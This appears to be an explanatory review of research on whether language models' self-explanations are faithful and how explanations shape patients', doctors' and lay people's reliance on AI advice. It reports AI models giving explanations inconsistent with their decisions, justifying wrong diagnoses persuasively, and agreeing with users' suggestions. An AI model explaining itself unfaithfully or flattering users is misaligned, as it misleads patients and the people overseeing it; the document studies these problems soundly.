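Another kind of test changes a fact that the explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. If a chatbot says a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, researchers can change the age and ask again. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this for several concepts in a question, then compares the measured effect of each with how often the model's explanations cite it. Suppose changing the patient's sex alters the answer in 40% of trials and changing his chest pain alters it in 5%. Explanations that nearly always cite the pain and never his sex would then be unfaithful, even if they sounded medically sensible.

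*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used related checks on older models. For example, a model can black out the words it identifies as important, then receive the redacted text in a new session. If it gives the same answer, it evidently didn't need those words. The results varied so much by model and task that the paper warns against trusting self-explanations in general.

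Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit language models. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma may change its answer. Models also keep answering when the relevant words are gone. For example, some still classify a review as positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling.

Researchers can manage the first two problems by repeating each question and comparing the effect of the edit with that of harmless edits. If removing a comma changes 5% of answers and removing a symptom changes 6%, they have hardly any evidence that the symptom matters. The third problem is harder to interpret. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged answer may show that the explanation was wrong. But the deleted words may also have been one of several reasons that were each enough to produce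 the answer, just as covering one dark corner of a photo leaves three others.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a version that edits the explanation instead of the question. In a new session, the model receives the original question and an explanation minimally edited to support a different answer. If it switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A switch shows that the model responds to an explanation it is given, but not that the original explanation influenced the first answer. A model that follows any text in its prompt would pass, even though hint tests treat the same tendency to follow suggestions as a source of hidden influence.

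### Predicting the next answer

A third test is counterfactual simulation, in which a person uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to an altered question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measured how widely a self-explanation applies to new questions and how often the predictions people draw from it are right.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, each pair was two real records differing in at most two features. The tested model decided the first case and explained its decision. Five other language models then predicted its decision on the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

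The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

NSG = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, the gain is 7.5 of a possible 25 percentage points, so NSG is 0.3, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They raised ordinary accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations were most useful for decisions about diabetes, with an average score of 43%, and least useful for moral dilemmas, with 6%. Scores fell short of 100% partly because a model that gives inconsistent answers can't be perfectly predictable, however good its explanations are. One Qwen model scored 36%, when its highest possible score was about 78%.

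Explanations from the leading models led all five predictors to the wrong prediction 6% to 9% of the time, and those from the smallest model did so 15% of the time. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle is clear and easy to apply, but it can't explain both decisions.

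### Whether the model knows something others don't

An explanation could help with predictions without containing anything specific to the model, by pointing out what usually matters in such cases. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The original explanations worked better for all five model families. For GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The advantage was smaller for the other families, between 1.7 and 3 percentage points.

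Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's own explanations were consistently more helpful than another model's, but the other model's explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit without access to the first model's internals. Even the rest might not come from introspection. A model that tends to give weight to age may mention age whenever it discusses such a case, without any record of how it reached this particular decision.

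Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with attributions put into words. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
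| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Explanation after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most important sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word or word fragment, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The chain of thought helped most, but partly because it contained information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18. Evidence rewritten as readable prose was less useful than a stiff template that quoted the relevant sentence, which matters for anyone building a narrator.

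These tests used language models in place of people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by the same researchers, includes a study with 28 volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The volunteers saw each question first without the explanation, so part of the small improvement in accuracy may come from seeing the question twice.

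The explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, and could mislead when they included a vivid but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to wrongly expect GPT-4 to call police work dangerous. Language models matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, and chance agreement on yes-or-no questions would be around 50%. A large gain for GPT-5 mini is therefore weak evidence that a patient would gain as much.

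### Training models to report their own workings

Ordinary training doesn't reward faithful explanations, so developers can try to reward them directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of examples in which existing interpretability methods supplied the correct explanation. The models learned to describe the information in their internal features, the effects of changing their activations, and the influence of particular input tokens on their output.

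For the last of these, a training example might state that the answer changes from "harmless" to "suspicious" if the word "growing" is added to the question. Software can produce such statements by running the model on the question with and without the word, so nobody has to guess the reason.

The trained models could also, to some extent, answer questions unlike those in the examples. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This supports the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found and suggests that training can increase it. But the method can be no more accurate than the answers used for training, so a model trained on flawed attributions would learn to repeat their flaws in fluent explanations.

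Mayne and colleagues suggest using their score as a training target. That would reward explanations for helping other language models make predictions, so developers would need to check separately that people benefit too. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* proposes a safeguard for such training, which is to train one kind of explanation, such as "what if" statements, and test whether other kinds also improve. If they don't, the model has probably learned only to do well on one test.

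### Explanation by dialogue

Unlike a heat map, a chatbot can respond when a patient misunderstands its explanation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes building explanation methods around this ability. In agentic interpretability, a model actively helps a person understand it better over several turns of conversation, based on its estimate of what the person knows.

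They compare this to teaching. A chess program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then design puzzles to introduce one of its own concepts. Similarly, a chatbot might detect that the woman takes "irregular" to mean large and show her two moles of the same size with different borders.

However, the chatbot's picture of the user can also distort its explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to agree with people, which makes their explanations more convincing to those who already hold the same view. If the woman suggests that the colour was the real reason, the chatbot may accept her suggestion because she made it.

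The answer to a "what if" question has a similar weakness. Suppose the chatbot advises her not to see a doctor because the mole hasn't changed in a year. She asks whether its advice would have been different if the mole had grown, and it answers yes. That answer is only the model's prediction about itself. She can test it by asking the original question in a new conversation, but describing the mole as growing, and repeating both versions a few times.

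Kim and colleagues accept that dialogue may miss important behaviour, and they recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work or for models that might deceive. Dialogue is also hard to evaluate because the person's questions are part of the method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the explanation depends on how the conversation goes, so two patients could leave with different accounts of the same decision. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that other people can check. This would help a doctor see what the chatbot told the woman, but the summary would be another self-explanation.

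They also imagine researchers questioning a model while changing its activations. The researchers would know what they had changed, so they could compare those changes with the model's account. Ordinary users couldn't do this, but it would be a useful check on a chatbot before its release.

### Reasons to use an explanation that may be unfaithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by whether people can act on them, as well as by their faithfulness. They propose three uses. A language model could put the results of a more faithful method into plain words, with checks like those used for narratives. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to her. Or several models could argue for different views, so that a group considers more possibilities before deciding. They report no experiments on these uses.

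It also claims that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which doesn't fit the second and third uses very well. If a chatbot describes a mole's border as ragged, the doctor can look at the mole and ignore the observation if it is wrong. A correct observation is useful even if it played no part in the chatbot's answer.

But a rejected loan applicant can't check the lender's reasons by looking at her own finances, so she needs an explanation that is faithful.

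## How explanations change what people understand and decide

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to a rejected loan applicant who misunderstands it. Simulatability tests measure understanding by asking people to predict the network's output, which is more reliable than asking them whether they understood.

Explanations have improved people's predictions of a model's behavior less than hoped. Hase and Bansal found few clear gains. GPT-4's explanations raised volunteers' confidence much more than their accuracy.

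Showing people how a model works can help them predict its output without helping them use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people on models that estimated apartment prices. The models gave the same estimates but differed in how many features they used and in whether people could see the calculation. People predicted the output better when they saw a calculation with few features. But they didn't follow the estimates more closely, and seeing the calculation made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in.

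Doctors can misjudge their own understanding too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, and 25 of them reported an improvement. But many relied on clinicians' ratings of how clear the explanations were. One study that compared six kinds of output found that clinicians' actual understanding often differed from their own assessment.

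### What an average conceals

Suppose a melanoma app is right about 80 of every 100 moles. With one display, people always follow the app, so they are also right about 80. With another, they correctly judge 70 of the 80 moles the app gets right and 10 of the 20 it gets wrong, so they are again right about 80.

People are equally accurate on average with the two displays, but the first causes complete over-reliance, since people follow every one of the app's mistakes. The difference matters if the app gets worse, perhaps because a new phone takes darker pictures. If the app is then right about only 64 moles and people behave as before, they are right about 64 with the first display and 74 with the second.

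Following the AI can still be best if it is much more accurate than the person. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, mainly in tasks that required a decision. Explanations made no significant difference. People also reject good advice, so over-reliance is only part of the problem.

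### Judging moles with four kinds of help

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. They recruited 623 people without medical training and taught them the common warning signs of melanoma. Each person then sorted 12 photos into melanomas and harmless moles. The researchers picked the photos so that the AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly, close to its usual accuracy.

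They randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and the others explained the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photos or a short text. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
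| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Across all displays, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, so the AI did more to prevent needless worry than to catch cancers. Anyone who had always copied the AI's answer would have scored 83.3%.

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. Whether they beat the bare prediction on average depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *p*, and the effects in the table hold for any value of *p*, written explanations are better when

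13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) > 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*), so the AI must be right more than about 58% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an AI with written explanations must be right about 61% of the time to improve on no help. Any AI worth using with written explanations would therefore exceed the 58% threshold, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would always choose written explanations.

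An average also counts all mistakes equally. For every 1,000 photos at the trial's accuracy, switching from bare predictions to written explanations would add about 40 correct answers where the AI is right and lose about 11 where it is wrong. The switch does more harm than good if each lost answer matters more than about 3.7 times as much as each added one. A lost correct diagnosis of melanoma could easily matter that much.

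These calculations are rough. Each person saw only two photos that the AI got wrong, and the four displays didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy. Written explanations did more damage than the prediction alone, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.035). People would probably also stop following an AI that was wrong four times out of ten, which would change the effects.

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures for written explanations and the 14.6-point drop with the prediction alone are the same in the journal as in the preprint, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

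The software retrieved similar cases only from photos with the same label as the AI's prediction, a flaw that may explain some of the 17-point drop. If the AI wrongly predicted melanoma, people saw three melanomas, even if the most similar photos in the training data showed harmless moles.

The trial also made the task easier than it would be at home, because people had good photos and only two possible answers, and someone had already decided which information mattered. In another trial, nearly 1,300 people used either a chatbot or their usual methods to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and where to seek help. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the chatbot users made no better decisions than the others, partly because they often didn't know what information the chatbot needed.

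A general chatbot may also be less accurate than the network in the trial. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave images of 200 biopsied lesions to two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each diagnosed 42% correctly, compared with 62% for an older image network that Lynch had trained further on skin photos. These percentages can't be compared with the 58% threshold, because the models chose from six diagnoses and every lesion had worried a clinician enough to order a biopsy. But they suggest that a chatbot can explain its diagnoses fluently even when most of them are wrong.

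### Whether doctors resist bad advice

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photo without a list of options. The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians check an explanation against what they know, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

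The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. Without the AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose, whereas the lay participants started at almost 70%. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but the accuracy figures would not have changed. Counting how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer would be a fairer test.

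A comparison with 320 medical students is more useful because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the idea that experience protects people from relying too much on AI, although the students' low starting accuracy may also hide some of the harm from incorrect advice.

Written explanations also affected physicians differently from lay people. They improved physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference was not significant. However, physicians who read them had a better sense of when they were right, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

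Radiologists benefited from explanations in a trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a single answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

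The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped because it made radiologists better able to spot and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

Their own figures don't fully support that explanation:

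| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses with wrong reasons that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only its answer, but less often than when they saw the list. The benefit of the reasoning over the plain answer may have come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 solved one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step.

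Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for the accuracy of the advice. But it made no significant difference in cases where all three forms were right or all three were wrong. The trial had only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group. It is promising evidence that reasoning helps experts, but it doesn't establish how.

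Most other studies of medical images also report benefits for doctors. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, explanations improved decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions. Only six studies measured safety, and two of those reported that explanations made it worse.

Explanations can raise trust without making doctors more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists became more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it explained its predictions. Xu and colleagues cite it among studies in which explanations had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

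### When explanations help lay people

Some trials with lay people had better results. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 people online whether passages from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Participants answered with no help, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved their performance, especially when the AI was confident or the participant was unsure.

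Genc and colleagues expected explanations to help in two ways. If a person's first impression is wrong and the AI disagrees, a good explanation would make the correction easier to accept. If the person and the AI are both wrong, the explanation might be so weak that the person doubts the answer. They found that people were more likely to correct a wrong first impression when the AI explained its recommendation, even if the recommendation was also wrong.

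This result seems to contradict the dermatology trial, in which written explanations made the AI's mistakes more damaging. The difference may be because readers can compare an explanation with the words of a report, but can't easily judge whether a lesion's border is irregular enough to suggest cancer. The result also concerns people who started with the wrong answer. An explanation that makes people doubt themselves will help this group but harm those who started with the right answer, so a developer needs to measure its effect on both.

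Leichtmann and colleagues (2023) tested a decision with more obvious dangers in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust and Human Behavior in a High-Risk Decision Task*. On a virtual mushroom hunt, 410 people had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones, using an app that identified mushrooms from photos. Some also saw examples of similar mushrooms and the parts of the photo that had influenced the app's identification.

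People who saw these explanations made better decisions, and their trust matched the app's reliability more closely. Teaching people how the AI worked didn't improve their decisions, and those who knew more about mushrooms or AI did no better. This is encouraging for developers, who can't expect users to take a course first. However, the mushrooms were virtual, and people may check an app more or less carefully when they are about to eat real ones.

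### Why vague and unfaithful reasons persuade

The texts in the dermatology trial weren't faithful explanations of the AI's predictions. An image network made the prediction, then OpenAI's GPT-4V was given only the photo and the predicted label and told to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person. The instructions didn't allow GPT-4V to dispute the label, so it justified the label whether or not it was correct.

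In one case, the network labelled a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's text listed the mole's border, colour and mismatched halves as warning signs. Xu and colleagues report that the texts rarely contained made-up features. More often, they included warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see in the photo.

A person who reads that a mole is uneven will look at the photo, see some unevenness and take this as confirmation. But a feature is good evidence only if it is much more common in melanomas than in harmless moles. Suppose melanomas and harmless moles are equally common, and 90% of melanomas and 80% of harmless moles look slightly uneven. Seeing the unevenness raises the probability of melanoma from 50% to only 53%. A more specific feature, found in 60% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles, would raise it to 86%. The vague reason is easier to confirm by looking,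 so it can be more persuasive even though it is much weaker evidence.

Three dermatologists rated the trial's explanations for correctness and how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right, low-quality texts improved lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than low-quality heat maps did, and 9.2 points more than low-quality similar cases. The preprint's comparison shows that low-quality text persuades people more than low-quality pictures do. Zewe reports a broader finding in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

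Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because reading it takes less effort than interpreting a heat map or comparing photos. A phrase such as "irregular border" may also change what people see in an ambiguous photo. Both ideas are plausible, but the trial didn't test them.

People with professional training can also miss an unfaithful explanation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 47 law students and an unfair model for bail decisions. Explanations that hid the unfair features made the students trust the model more. Their legal knowledge let them judge whether the stated reasons were proper grounds for bail, but not whether the model had used those reasons.

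### Whether developers should aim for plausibility

Many researchers treat plausibility as a sign of a good explanation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method with numbers, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

The paper objects to judging explanations by the parts of an input that people mark as important. A dermatologist's outline of a mole is a sensible standard for judging whether a network can find the mole in a photo. But it is a sensible standard for judging whether an explanation shows what the network used only if the network works as dermatologists do.

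Plausible explanations can cause harm even when they are faithful enough, because some of them will accompany wrong decisions. The paper calls these misleading explanations. It argues that making every explanation more convincing produces more of these and removes a clue that users could have used to spot mistakes.

An example shows how much that clue can help. Suppose an app correctly classifies 80 of 100 moles. A user accepts its answer when the explanation convinces her, and otherwise relies on her own judgement, which is right 70% of the time.

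| Explanations that convince her | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 |
| 60 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones | 77.5 |
| 70 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones | 87.5 |

She accepts 75 answers in each of the last two rows, so the explanations are equally convincing overall. She beats the app only in the last row, where the explanations for right answers are more convincing than those for wrong ones. If the remaining 25 explanations were also convincing, her score would fall from 87.5 to 80.

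The paper therefore recommends against choosing or training explanation methods for plausibility as an end in itself. Developers could instead aim for explanations that are more plausible when the decision is better. This is a better goal, but it isn't easy to reach, because developers know which answers are wrong during training but not for a new patient. If they could reliably tell, the app could warn her directly.

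Persuasive explanations can also improve decisions. In the dermatology trial, the most persuasive explanations produced the highest average accuracy because the AI was right more often than the people it advised. Persuading a patient who would otherwise ignore good advice could save her life. But a bad app's explanations can be just as persuasive, and a patient who has seen only the explanation can't tell whether the app is good. Independently measured accuracy, such as the number of similar moles that turned out to be melanomas, gives her a sound reason to follow the advice.

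An explanation can also be easy to understand without being plausible. "The app relied mainly on the dark corners of your photo" is clear, and the woman needs to notice that the reason is odd. Developers should make explanations readable, but they shouldn't replace an odd reason with a more sensible one.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

The most obvious remedy for over-reliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants judge each photo first without the AI, then again with it. Others saw the AI's advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

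Whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own decision made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians. When the AI came first, the share of lay people who were right only on photos the AI got right was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the increase wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues call these results clear evidence for letting clinicians decide first, which seems too strong because final accuracy didn't differ significantly.

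Deciding first may also make people ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when shown before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Someone who has already settled on "harmless" may stick to that answer despite a correct warning. The best order therefore depends on whether an app's users more often follow wrong advice or ignore correct advice.

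In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of slowing people down in an experiment with 199 participants. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

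Showing the AI's confidence is less of a burden, but the dermatology trial suggests that it isn't enough. Predictions shown without an explanation came with a confidence level, and wrong ones still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points. In an interview with Columbia DBMI, Xu said health apps should warn people plainly when they should not rely on an answer. This would help only if the app could detect when it was likely to be wrong, and people might learn to ignore frequent warnings.

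Xu and colleagues also suggest replacing text with similar cases, because comparing photos makes people look more carefully. In their trial, similar cases did less damage than text when the AI was wrong, but they also helped less when it was right. Retrieving cases with both labels might reduce the damage further, though they didn't test that.

Some people may need more protection than others from the AI's mistakes. Lay people who were right only when the AI was right had scored 65.8% without the AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. The way they formed the groups exaggerates this, because a skilled person is more likely to answer correctly in one of the two cases the AI got wrong, and so be placed in the other group.

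In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that forced people to think helped those who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. An app that made everyone decide before seeing the AI's answer could therefore help least the users who would rather accept the answer and move on.
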